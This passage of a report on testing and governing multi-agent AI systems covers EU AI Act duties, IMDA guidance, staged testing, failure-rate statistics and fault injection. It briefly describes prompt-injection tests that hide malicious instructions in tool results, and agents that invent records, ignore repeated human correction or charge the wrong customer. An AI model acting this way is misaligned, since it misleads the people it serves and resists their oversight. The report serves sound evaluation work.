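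Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance from features such as their faces. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant. The article does not specifically require a log of messages between agents, although it would be hard to monitor a group of agents properly without one.

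Article 13 covers transparency, mainly towards deployers, who must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose and limitations, the accuracy and robustness it showed in testing, the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. A correct explanation could be difficult to give for a group of agents, because the provider might know what each agent was supposed to do but not why they jointly rejected an application.

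Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This requirement is the closest the article comes to addressing the problems of multi-agent systems. Systems must also resist attempts to alter their behaviour, for example by poisoning training data or supplying inputs designed to cause mistakes.

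The article mentions technical redundancy, such as backups, as one way to achieve robustness. A backup agent helps if the first one crashes, but it helps less if both agents have the same weaknesses, so a provider that relies on redundancy should test for shared weaknesses.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before they put it on the market or into service, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Providers choose the pass mark themselves, but they must do so before they see the results.

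The high-risk rules were due to apply to most listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. An amendment in the Digital Omnibus package moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late.

One of those standards, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging for AI systems. It became a draft international standard in 2025, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote on the text. A draft can still change, so an organisation that designs its logs around it should check which version is current. Even a final international standard is voluntary. Under the AI Act, following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the European Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

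### Rules for one system and groups that change

Most of these rules rely on someone being able to describe a system before it starts work. Reid and colleagues point out that conventional risk assessment requires a complete list of the activities that an assessor is approving. Agents with broad tasks choose their own steps, so nobody can write that list. As a result, the people responsible for risk refuse to approve many agent systems, which never get past the experimental stage.

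Organisations usually restrict what the agents can do so that an ordinary risk assessment fits. This is sensible for an agent that pays small insurance claims, but it would make a general-purpose digital worker much less useful. Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation could approve an agent's plans rather than approving the agent once, or build up evidence about the agent over time, as it would with an apprentice. Nobody can discipline an AI system or hold it responsible as they could an apprentice, so a person still has to answer for what it does.

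Rules about change have a similar problem. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the procedure that shows it meets the requirements) after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A provider that replaces the model in every agent can see that it has to consider whether it needs a new assessment, but a group of agents can start to behave differently even though nobody has modified it.

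Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent looked for the list and created an empty file with a similar name. The others took this file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A review triggered only by new models, tools or prompts would not have started, because the change was to a file in shared storage.

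IMDA's approach copes better with such cases because unusual behaviour can also trigger a review. Its suggestion that small prompt changes may need only a light review is riskier. IMDA itself warns that small modifications can have large effects in complex systems. In the power grid example from the previous section, one agent's use of the word "stable" led another to cause a blackout. An edit that introduced that word would look minor to anyone reviewing only the first agent. It would therefore be better to decide how much testing an edit needs by asking which other agents use the output, because the size of the edit is a poor guide.

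Rules written for a single system are hardest to apply when agents from different organisations interact. Suppose an insurer's agents set health insurance premiums and consult an agent at a medical clinic. The AI Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components. But the clinic's agent may not count as a component, because it belongs to a separate organisation with its own purposes. The two systems could each meet the requirements without anyone having tested how they behave together.

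Each organisation also normally keeps its own logs, identities and monitoring, and these don't fit together unless the organisations arrange it.

Reid and colleagues compare the common infrastructure needed for different companies' agents with the framework for international aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow a common framework. Groups of companies can agree on a similar framework for their agents, with common message formats, identities and rules for disputes. Current public guidance can encourage such agreements, but it doesn't provide the common infrastructure.

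### Industry and technical standards

Private standards fill some of these gaps. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for them. Reid and colleagues note that the standard requires companies to log the full chain of execution. This is firmer than the official guidance, but it applies only to companies that choose certification. A customer or insurer could also write the requirement into a supplier's contract.

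OWASP, a non-profit known for its software security guidance, publishes a threat modelling guide for multi-agent systems and a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications. IMDA recommends both as further reading. They can help testers decide which attacks to test, such as forged messages between agents and poisoned memory. Like the joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies, they focus on security, and a system that resists every listed attack can still be unreliable.

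Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a system misbehave). Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents it as a way to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. The standard covers generative AI in general, so it would not by itself settle how to test a group of agents.

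### What the documents leave open

The documents agree that organisations should limit what agents can do, test them under realistic conditions, consider attacks, keep people accountable and continue monitoring after deployment. IMDA and Reid and colleagues also agree that testing agents individually is not enough. They differ very little on principles, and an organisation could follow both without much conflict.

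IMDA asks for repeated tests but sets no number of runs, which makes the principles hard to turn into a test plan. An insurer that tests its system on 100 claims and one that tests on 100,000 could both say they have tested repeatedly. If a serious fault affected one claim in 1,000, and each claim carried the same independent risk, the first insurer would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

The documents don't set general pass marks either. The AI Act requires providers to choose thresholds in advance, and IMDA's case studies show companies choosing their own. For example, Cyber Sierra stops its agent for filling in security questionnaires if an answer still fails either of two automated checks after three attempts. This rule is clear, but it was designed for one product and doesn't establish how often a multi-agent system may fail before it is unfit for use.

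One figure wouldn't suit every system, because a group of agents that drafts meeting notes can tolerate more mistakes than one that sends payments, and a fixed number could soon be out of date. But guidance could still require organisations to report how many runs they did, how they chose the cases and what failure rate they were prepared to accept. Without that information, a customer can't tell whether two suppliers that follow the same framework have done even roughly similar amounts of testing.

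Log formats are also left open. IMDA suggests that organisations consider OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, but does not prescribe a common set of fields for agents. Reid and colleagues list the kinds of information investigators need but do not prescribe a format. A company that controls all its agents can use its own format without difficulty. When several companies are involved, investigators may be unable to combine their logs even if each company's logs are complete, for instance because the companies use different identifiers for the same task.

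The guidance covers explanation least. Governments and standards bodies generally ask organisations to tell people what agents are allowed to do, and sometimes to explain an individual recommendation. IMDA gives the example of Workday, whose recruitment agent lists the data and main factors behind each recommendation. The documents offer only one way to check whether an explanation of a group of agents' behaviour is correct, which is the exercise in which reviewers reconstruct completed runs.

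Some of these gaps reflect how new the subject is. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Singapore's digital minister called for better methods and test data for multi-agent systems, and said of standards that "these are still very early days". Reid and colleagues also list standards for multi-agent evaluation as an open problem. For now, each organisation has to decide how much testing is enough, and should record its reasons before it sees the results.

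## How does testing proceed in stages, and when is the evidence enough to go further?

Testing normally starts where mistakes do no harm and moves closer to actual use as evidence builds up. Reid and colleagues (2025) divide it into four stages: simulation, testing in a sandbox with realistic tools, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage also checks the results of the one before it. If the agents behave differently in the sandbox than they did in simulation, the testers should find out why before customers use the system.

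Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is no widely accepted measure of when a stage of agent testing has produced enough evidence. Testers of ordinary software can count how much of the code their tests have run, but that reveals little about an agent, because the same few lines of code can lead to thousands of different sequences of actions. Testers can still use statistics to work out how much a given number of successful runs proves, provided the organisation has decided what counts as success.

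### Simulation

It makes sense to check the parts of a group before simulating the whole. Capsalis (2025), in *Testing Multi-Agent Systems in the LLM Age*, recommends testing individual agents first, then how they handle tools and handoffs, and then the whole system. The early checks take few resources and catch obvious defects, such as a hotel-booking agent that can't read the trip planner's requests.

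A simulation then puts the real agents into an artificial environment that responds to their actions, and lets them interact. It also needs the channels and databases the agents share, and the controls that will limit them once deployed. The environment can be a simple program or another language model that makes up what happens next. For the fictional insurer, it might generate claims, receipts and emails from impatient customers, and simulate a bank that accepts payments.

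Reid and colleagues describe simulation as the main method of testing before deployment, because an agent's decisions depend on everything that has happened to it so far. An agent may behave quite differently after several rounds of messages than it did at the start, and there are far too many possible histories to test by hand with single prompts.

Testers can vary the length of the runs, the number of agents, the wording of prompts or the information each agent receives. They can also break a tool or add a malfunctioning agent. They measure how often the group completes its task, how far errors spread and how many messages the agents exchange. Frequent failures should keep the group from moving to the next stage. So should a large change in behaviour after a trivial change to a prompt, because a group that sensitive will be hard to predict in other settings.

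The simplifications that make a simulation practical to run also hide problems. Short runs miss what happens once agents have adapted to each other, and testing an agent with three tools won't reveal that it would choose badly among thirty. More detail helps only up to a point, because a detailed simulation can resemble insurers in general and still be hard to match to a specific one.

### Testing with realistic tools

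In the sandbox, the agents use the actual tools or close copies, cut off from the outside world. The insurer could connect its agents to a copy of the policy database and a test version of the bank's payment service. Testers vary the claims, the workload and customer behaviour, and make some tools slow or unavailable. Huo and colleagues recommend checking each run's output and its side effects, including changed records and calls to outside services, and noting delays and how well the system recovers from errors. Any failure that had no warning signs in the simulation is a reason to pause, and a payment without the required approval should stop the project until someone finds the cause.

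The starting point of a test run affects what it can show. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a 2026 survey, compares two tests that hide malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tools. InjecAgent gives the agent a result that already contains the instructions and checks what it does next. AgentDojo has the agent use working tools in an environment that changes as it acts, and checks the state at the end. InjecAgent can show how an agent reacts to the instructions, but not whether it would have encountered them during a complete task. Similarly, an insurer that starts every run with a finished claim file tests its payment agent but learns nothing about how errors get into the file.

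The agents in the sandbox should have the same models, prompts, tools and memory as those the organisation will deploy. Reid and colleagues warn that anyone who rewords a prompt or adds a tool is effectively testing a different agent. Testing with a cheaper model saves money, but the results may not carry over. In *AgenTest*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested customer service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company with two models, keeping the prompts, tools and business rules the same. The agents broke 89 rules with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 with Qwen-3.8-Flash. The reasons also differed. The agents tried to follow a written rule but got it wrong in 45 cases with Qwen, compared with 17 with DeepSeek.

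A group of agents has more settings to keep constant, such as the number of copies of each agent and the contents of their shared memory, and testers should record all of them. If a vendor can update a model without notice, the organisation should ask for a fixed version, because otherwise it may deploy a system it has never tested.

### Scoring runs that can succeed in different ways

One of Capsalis's checks is whether an agent gives the same output each time it receives the same prompt. That works for converting dollars to pounds but is too strict for most of what agents do. Two letters to a customer can differ in every sentence and both be acceptable, and the insurer's agents can read the receipts before or after the plumber's report. Huo and colleagues suggest judging the spread of results over many runs, using rules that allow legitimate variation but are precise enough to catch real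 failures.

The simplest way to judge a run is to check only the final state, such as whether the right amount reached the right account. This allows any route to the result, but it misses many failures. In *AgenTest*, about 60% of the runs in which an agent broke a rule could not be identified from the final state alone. Some of these runs left the database unchanged, and others left it in a state that a correct run could also have produced.

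In one example, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a checked bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The database now contains a valid reservation with one more bag, just as it would if Bob had asked. The mistake is visible only in the agent's steps, which don't include checking whose reservation it was.

To catch such mistakes, testers can list the steps that every acceptable run must include and those it must not. Quan and colleagues built a system that automates this. It extracts business rules from an agent's prompt and tool descriptions, and uses a language model's general knowledge to suggest unwritten rules. It turns each rule into a specific situation, such as a customer asking to cancel a ticket without meeting any of the cancellation conditions. It then creates a matching booking, has a simulated customer make the request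 and checks the agent's actions against criteria fixed before the run.

Ordinary code can check most of these criteria, such as whether two customer numbers match or one step came before another. A language model judges the rest, such as whether the customer really agreed to a charge, and it makes some errors. When two of the researchers reviewed the runs with DeepSeek, they confirmed 161 of the 195 violations the system had reported.

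About half of the rules that the DeepSeek agents broke, including the one about other people's reservations, were not in their instructions. But 12% of the rules that the system produced were wrong, so someone who knows the business should review the list. The method also tests one rule at a time and missed some failures that arose when a customer wanted several things in the same conversation.

Quan and colleagues tested single agents, but lists of steps also work for testing groups of agents. The insurer could require the fraud check to finish before the payment agent acts, and forbid any agent from opening another customer's file. It wouldn't need to specify the order in which the agents read documents.

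Testers also need something to compare a score with. Reid and colleagues recommend running a single agent on all or part of the same work to find out whether the group adds anything, and using a human team's results where they exist. A system that makes mistakes on 2% of claims is not necessarily better than insurance staff who make mistakes on 4%, because staff mistakes tend to be scattered, while a group of agents could get every claim of one type wrong. The insurer should therefore also compare which claims go wrong and how much the mistakes cost.

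### How many successful runs are enough?

Suppose each run of a system fails independently with probability p. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures occur in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability equals 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small.

If a system completes 300 runs without a failure, that supports the claim that it fails less than 1% of the time, because a system that failed in 1% of runs would get through all 300 only about 5% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure for 1% as 299 runs. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

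A rule that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system that fails in 0.5% of runs meets a limit of 1%, but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Allowing some failures and requiring more runs reduces this risk. With one failure, an organisation needs 473 runs to support "below 1%", and with two it needs 628.

Testing takes many more runs when the failure rate is close to the limit, as *CORE-RL* (2026) shows for systems that learn by trial and error. If 0.5% of runs fail, around 1,200 runs are enough to support "below 1%", but if 0.9% fail, it takes more than 20,000. *CORE-RL* therefore suggests adding runs in steps, and only while the system still has a realistic chance of passing. This saves money, but a team that checks after every batch and stops as soon as the figures look good will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time, unless it uses a bound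 designed for repeated checking.

Counting runs is impractical when failures are very rare. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that supporting a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. Even at more ordinary rates, a clean result can be weak evidence. Kaur compares a system that causes harm in 0.1% of trials with one that does so in 0.05%. The worse system is 77% as likely as the better one to complete 520 trials without causing harm, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart.

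Reid and colleagues recommend looking for rare failures by attacking the system and interfering with it during simulation, which is usually more productive than repeating ordinary runs. Code can also prevent some dangerous actions. If the bank connection rejects every payment over $1,000 that lacks an officer's approval, the insurer can verify that one piece of software instead of relying on thousands of runs to show that the agents respect the limit.

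All these figures assume that runs are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose the insurer runs each of 30 claims ten times. Runs of the same claim share its difficulties, such as a blurred receipt, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 107 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 2.8%.

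If runs of the same claim always had the same result, the 300 runs would provide only as much evidence as 30 independent runs. Testers can't measure the correlation between repeated runs from a test without any failures, so they have to estimate it from earlier runs in which something went wrong. Repeating a claim is a good way to check whether the agents treat it consistently, but running 300 different claims once each is better for estimating the failure rate.

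The test cases also have to resemble actual use. In *AgenTest*, the DeepSeek agents broke the rule being tested in 1.2% of 504 runs with simulated customers who stated their requests plainly and cooperated. Quan and colleagues then added about 1,000 runs with more awkward customers, who, for example, made false claims or held back details until the agent asked, and the rate across all runs rose to 7.7%. The failure rate an airline should expect depends on how its own customers behave, so neither figure predicts it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues more generally that statistical guarantees for agents rest on assumptions that audits do not test, and that the guarantees can change substantially when those assumptions change.

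### From the sandbox to actual use

Reid and colleagues suggest using a safety factor to allow for the difference between tests and actual use. Testers multiply the failure rate in simulation by this factor, which should be small for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and larger for a complicated one. If 0.4% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, the organisation plans for a 2% failure rate in actual use.

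The method's weakness is that it has no rule for choosing the margin. Two teams with the same 0.4% result could multiply it by margins of 3 and 10 and get 1.2% and 4%. If the limit is 2%, the same evidence would lead the first team to release its system and the second to hold it back. Engineers can base the safety factor for a steel beam on a long record of loads and failures, but no such record exists yet for groups of agents.

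Multiplying the observed failure rate by a margin also fails when a simulation produces no failures, because the result is always zero. It makes more sense to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean runs that bound is 1%, so a margin of 5 gives a planning figure of 5%. But no margin can account for a type of failure that the simulation can't produce.

A pilot can replace some of this guesswork with measurements. If 0.5% of runs failed in the sandbox and 2% fail in the pilot, the margin for that system was a factor of 4, which gives the organisation a better starting point for setting the margin for its next system. A pilot of a few dozen cases is too small to measure this difference.

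IMDA recommends initially restricting who can use the agents, which tools they have and which systems they can reach. When GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025, it at first let only its own employees use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile GovTech built central logging and a way to connect approved tools. The next phase extends access to developers in other agencies, and later to outside contractors.

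In a pilot, an organisation can gradually increase the number of cases and the agents' freedom. It should measure failures, complaints, the time reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that people usually supervise a pilot more closely than they will supervise the finished system, which can hide coordination problems. For example, if a claims officer at an insurer corrects 12 out of 400 payments, the pilot may end without a wrong payment even though the agents got 3% wrong. The insurer should count those corrections as failures and, before the pilot ends, reduce supervision to the level planned for the finished system.

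A pilot should not expand if its results don't fit the earlier evidence. Suppose the failure rate estimated from sandbox tests was 0.5%, and three of the first 100 pilot claims fail. If the estimate were right, three or more failures would occur only about 1.4% of the time. This could be bad luck, but more likely the sandbox tests left something out.

### Deciding on release

An organisation should write its release criteria before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose limits that the system already meets. Huo and colleagues recommend separate criteria for correct results, safety and compliance with rules, based on many runs or on the steps the agents took. But they report that only about 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover matters such as security, speed or recovery from faults.

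An overall success rate is a poor criterion because it counts a clumsy letter and a leak of medical records as equal failures. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for software that reads financial documents. Each critical type of error, such as a wrong amount or currency, has its own limit, and the software may work without human review only if the upper bound for every type is below the limit for that type.

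Checking several limits at once takes more runs, because each extra check is another chance to be wrong. A simple solution is to divide the permitted 5% among the checks. With three types of error, each check needs a confidence level of about 98.3%. The fictional insurer might use these limits:

| Type of error | Highest acceptable rate | Independent runs needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| A customer sees another customer's data | 0.1% | about 4,100 |
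| The customer receives the wrong amount | 1% | about 410 |
| The letter gives a wrong reason for the decision | 5% | 80 |

The same runs can count towards all three limits, provided each run gives the agents an opportunity to make all three errors.

A system that meets the criteria can still make mistakes. If the insurer handles 20,000 claims a year, a bound of 1% allows up to 200 wrong payments. These are part of the residual risk, the risk that remains after all the testing and controls. Whether 200 wrong payments are acceptable is a business decision, which a named person with the authority to make it should record in writing. The insurer can also reduce the risk without improving the agents. For example, if the agents are allowed to settle only claims under $500, each mistake costs less, although mistakes are just as frequent.

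Huo and colleagues also want organisations to decide before release which decisions a person must approve, which someone will review afterwards, and how to return to the earlier process if the system fails. An insurer can restore last month's software in minutes, but that won't recover money already sent or remove a false note from the agents' shared memory. Rehearsing the return in the sandbox should therefore include repairing the data.

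### Monitoring and retesting

Full deployment is also a stage of testing, because some failures appear only after months of interaction or in cases that nobody imagined. The workload, the customers and the contents of memory now change without testers varying them. The organisation compares failure rates, delays and costs with those at launch. IMDA recommends automatic alerts, for example when an agent tries to access data without authorisation or repeats the same tool call too often. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should stop the agent until a person has reviewed the case.

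Alerts only catch the kinds of problems someone anticipated, so experts should also read a random sample of traces. The insurer's sample should include claims that appeared to go well, since many of the failures in *AgenTest* left no sign in the final result.

Failures in actual use can become tests for later versions. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds such tests automatically. It searches records of past sessions for a particular kind of bad behaviour and cuts each record off just before the agent's mistake. Another model then continues from that point, and a panel of language models grades its next turn. The system built 107 sets of tests, with 4,125 cases in total, from about 250,000 sessions.

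Nine leading models passed an average of only 26.7% of test cases drawn from situations in which an agent had already gone wrong. They passed 67.9% of the cases that required a correctly formed tool call, but just 8.1% of those that required checking something before going on. Because every case comes from an earlier failure, these results don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary work. The tests also stop after one turn, so they can't show whether another agent in the group would have caught the mistake. They are still an inexpensive way to check whether a new version repeats an old error.

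Agents should be retested after any change that triggers a review under IMDA's framework, such as a new model or a modified tool, and after any change to their permissions or arrangement. If the insurer makes a small edit to one agent's prompt, it could rerun the standard tests for that agent and for every agent that uses that agent's output. A new model calls for the full set of tests and probably another pilot. IMDA recommends reassessing the risks immediately when a change affects high-stakes decisions.

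Quan and colleagues recommend rerunning the same tests whenever the model changes. Much of the preparation can be reused because the rules in *AgenTest* come from the prompts, tool descriptions and general knowledge of the business. The old results don't carry over, however, so if the insurer has 3,000 clean runs with one model and switches to another, it has to start counting again from zero.

The same applies when developers fix a fault. Suppose the system fails in run 212, the developers correct a prompt, and the remaining 88 runs succeed. The insurer then has 88 successes for the corrected system, not 299 out of 300, because the first 212 runs tested a different system. For retesting, it needs to hold back some claims that the developers have never seen, since they may have adjusted the prompt to suit the original 300.

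### Agents whose tasks nobody can list

The testing described so far depends on having a reasonable sample of the agents' future work. Testers can draw up such a sample for insurance claims, but not for a group of agents that does whatever a company's staff ask. For such agents, the three options from the previous section remain: restricting the agents, approving each plan, or extending trust as they gain experience.

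Restricting agents to a list of tasks makes ordinary testing possible again, but it also makes the agents much less useful, and staff may use unapproved ones instead. It also offers less protection than it appears to. The airline's agent was allowed to add bags to reservations, so its mistake with Bob's reservation was within its list of tasks.

Approving each plan keeps the agents useful, because a person can judge a task nobody foresaw, but it takes a lot of work. If a company's agents produce 2,000 plans a day and each takes two minutes to read, the company needs more than eight people who do nothing else. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. Taneja and Weber (2026) argue in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that people eventually switch off a control that interrupts them at every consequential action, which leaves them worse protected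 than before. GovTech had a milder version of this problem and let its developers use sandboxes in which the assistants could run some commands without asking.

Plans are also an incomplete guide to what agents will do. An agent changes its steps when a search fails or another agent sends an unexpected message. In a multi-agent system, a reviewer may approve the orchestrator's plan without seeing how the specialist agents plan to carry out their parts.

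Supervision takes less and less human time if people trust an agent more as they gain experience with it, but they tend to extend that trust much too early. Taneja and Weber, whose company develops controls of this kind, calculate that ten approvals in a row without a problem are still compatible with a failure rate of 25.9%. They propose calculating the required number of approvals from the failure rate the organisation will accept. Even then, a clean record under supervision may be due more to the supervisor than to the agent. It is also weak evidence about tasks the agent has never done, and it goes out of date when the agent gets a new model.

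These objections affect different kinds of work, so an organisation can reasonably use all three policies. Trust based on experience suits frequent tasks with small consequences. An agent that sorts 300 emails a day could produce the evidence for "below 1%" in a day, if the emails are varied enough and someone checks the results. For a task that comes up once a month, the same evidence would take 25 years, so a person should continue to approve those plans. When a mistake would be serious and irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database, restriction seems the best choice, because even a long record of success leaves too much risk.

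## How is a group of agents tested against faults and attacks?

The staged tests described so far mostly use ordinary work. To find out how a group copes when something goes wrong, testers have to introduce faults and stage attacks, and the two need different methods. Network faults hit messages at random, so testers can inject a representative sample of faults and estimate how often the group fails. But a fraudster whose forged receipt is rejected will try another one. The success rate of attacks in a test therefore depends on how hard the testers tried, and is a poor guide to how the group would fare against an attacker who tries harder.

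### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately introducing errors during a test to see how the system responds. In ordinary software, most faults cause a crash or an error message. Jia, Deng and colleagues point out in *MAS-FIRE* (2026) that agents coordinate in everyday language, so a fault can change what a message means without causing either.

Testers can inject faults wherever agents exchange information with something else. For the fictional insurer, a plan might look like this:

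| Place | Faults to inject | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Delay, loss, duplication, missing content | The receiving agent notices that the amount is missing and asks for it |
| Model calls | Timeout, empty or cut-off reply | The harness tries again, then passes the claim to a person |
| Tools | Outage, garbled result, plausible but wrong data | The agent compares the figure with the original receipt |
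| Memory | Lost history, outdated entry | The agent rereads the claim file and doesn't guess |
| Shared services | The claim file fails for all agents at once | Work stops, and nobody gets paid twice |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also pairs faults with expected responses. For example, an orchestrator should retry after a timeout and then escalate, and it should reassign a crashed agent's task. As with release criteria, testers should write down these expectations before the run.

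Agents handle obvious faults better than hidden ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five single-agent setups with twelve kinds of tool fault. The agents passed about 92% of the tests in which a tool failed openly, but only about 48% of those in which it returned bad data. Faults in model calls show a similar pattern. AgentChaos (2026), a tool that injects faults between agents and their models, lowered success rates by up to 50 percentage points. Empty and cut-off replies did more harm than the most severe faults because they spread through the group without triggering an error.

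Injected faults should also resemble those that occur in practice. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) draws its faults from 57,240 discussions of problems and fixes in open-source projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The faults are permanent, transient or intermittent. In 1,350 runs with two sizes of one open-weight model, the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one.

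A fault in a shared service affects many agents at once. If the insurer's claim file becomes unavailable for a minute, all five agents may keep retrying and overload it when it comes back, and a payment agent that never received a confirmation may pay again. In tests of five agent systems with AgentChaos, persistent faults in model calls cancelled out the advantages of the better-designed systems. Testing only one brief fault at a time would not reveal this effect.

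### Containment, amplification and recovery

A group of agents contains a fault if it keeps the damage from spreading beyond where the fault occurred, amplifies the fault if the damage grows, and recovers if it completes the task anyway. Jia and colleagues measure recovery by taking the tasks a group solves in normal runs and calculating the share it still solves with the fault. If the insurer's agents settle 90 of 100 test claims correctly in normal runs, and 63 of those 90 when a message loses part of its content, their recovery score is 70%.

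They also count how often the group responds to a fault, how often that response repairs the immediate error, and how often the group then completes the task. A group can repair the error and still fail the task. When Jia and colleagues corrupted tool calls, the systems repaired every error they responded to, but in some cases they completed only slightly more than 61% of the tasks.

Running the same task with and without a fault is the most direct way to see what the fault changes. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for existing systems. Developers mark the points at which agents exchange messages, use tools or call models. They run a task normally to produce a trace, then choose a fault and where it should occur, and run the task again. The second trace has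 the same structure and labels the injected fault, so developers can compare the runs step by step. The tool can delay, drop or shorten messages, and it can make tools and models respond slowly, fail or return garbled output.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tested the effect of delays on 30 programming tasks, running each task five times in each condition. They delayed either one model call or one message by one second and measured how much longer the run took. In a simple chain of two agents, delaying the model call added an average of 1.05 seconds, and delaying the message added 1.30 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents design, write and test software, the averages were 48 and 59 seconds.

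The ChatDev figures probably overstate the effect. The medians were only 13.9 and 6.6, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. ChatDev's agents also take different steps each time, so two normal runs may well differ by many seconds. When the injected delay is just one second, that difference would look like amplification. Testers can allow for this by first comparing normal runs with each other, then checking whether the faulty runs fall outside the normal range.

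The trial injected only delays, so it doesn't show how far a wrong figure would spread. The tool can't yet inject faults into memory or coordination, and it leaves developers to compare the traces.

### One faulty agent in the group

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, studied what happens when one member of a group keeps making mistakes. They tested six systems, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on four kinds of task: programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts. In some runs they rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made errors that were hard to spot. In others they kept the instructions unchanged and inserted errors into the agent's messages, which let them control the number and type of errors.

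Hierarchical groups, in which a higher-level agent typically judges the work of others, lost 5.5 points on a scale of 100. Groups of peers lost 10.5 and one-way chains lost 23.7. Programming scores fell the most, by an average of 22.6 points. Faults near the top of a group also did more harm. In MetaGPT, a chain of agents modelled on a software company, the programming score was 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. The comparison included only two systems of each structure, so other differences between the systems may explain part of the ranking.

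Injected errors occasionally improved the results. An obvious error led another agent to ask for a correction, and the revision also fixed an older, unnoticed mistake. A test that uses only obvious errors can therefore make a group look more robust than it is.

Huang and colleagues then added two kinds of checking to two of the weaker systems. They told each agent to challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected every message. In a chain of three programming agents, the agent with rewritten instructions had reduced the score from 76.2 to 43.3. With both kinds of checking, the score rose to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss. However, the inspector was working properly in these runs, and one that shared the faulty agent's blind spots would presumably have caught fewer errors.

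Jia and colleagues tested what happens when the agent that checks the others' work is faulty. One of their systems, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables and has a judge agent that sends doubtful answers back for correction. They told the judge to trust the other agents unconditionally, then inserted errors into those agents' work. The system still solved 71% of the tasks it had solved before with DeepSeek-V3, but only 6% with GPT-5, the stronger model, because GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction more faithfully.

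The same system, Table-Critic, coped very well with other faults. When Jia and colleagues corrupted plans, it kept more than 89% of its successes with either model. MetaGPT, where each step depends on the one before, kept 44% to 56%. The checker can therefore be both a group's best protection and its weakest point, so a test plan should include faults in the checker's own instructions.

### Second routes and silent failures

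A group of agents can also fail because of faulty messages, even when every agent works normally. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the messages of three kinds of group, in more than 29,000 runs covering 100 tasks and three models. The first group was a simple chain. The second had a supervisor that gave work to another agent and judged the result. The third was the chain with an added direct route that carried a copy of the worker's evidence to the agent making the final decision.

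When there were faults in the agents' messages, the simple chain completed 3.3% of tasks, the supervised group 3.2% and the chain with a second route 53.0%. These rates are low partly because a run could fail even with the right answer if required evidence had been lost on the way.

The supervised group did no better than the chain, although hierarchies did best in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. This seems to be because the supervisor had only one source of evidence, whereas the judge in a debate compares several versions of an answer. Whether a system is hierarchical is therefore a poor guide to its robustness. It's more useful to ask whether the deciding agent has a second, independent source.

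The benefit of the second route was partly built into the experiment, since the route carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. The second route raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when a message with the worker's evidence was lost, but by less than 0.7 points when the fault occurred before the worker had produced its evidence. Switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, compared with 19% to 27% for adding the route.

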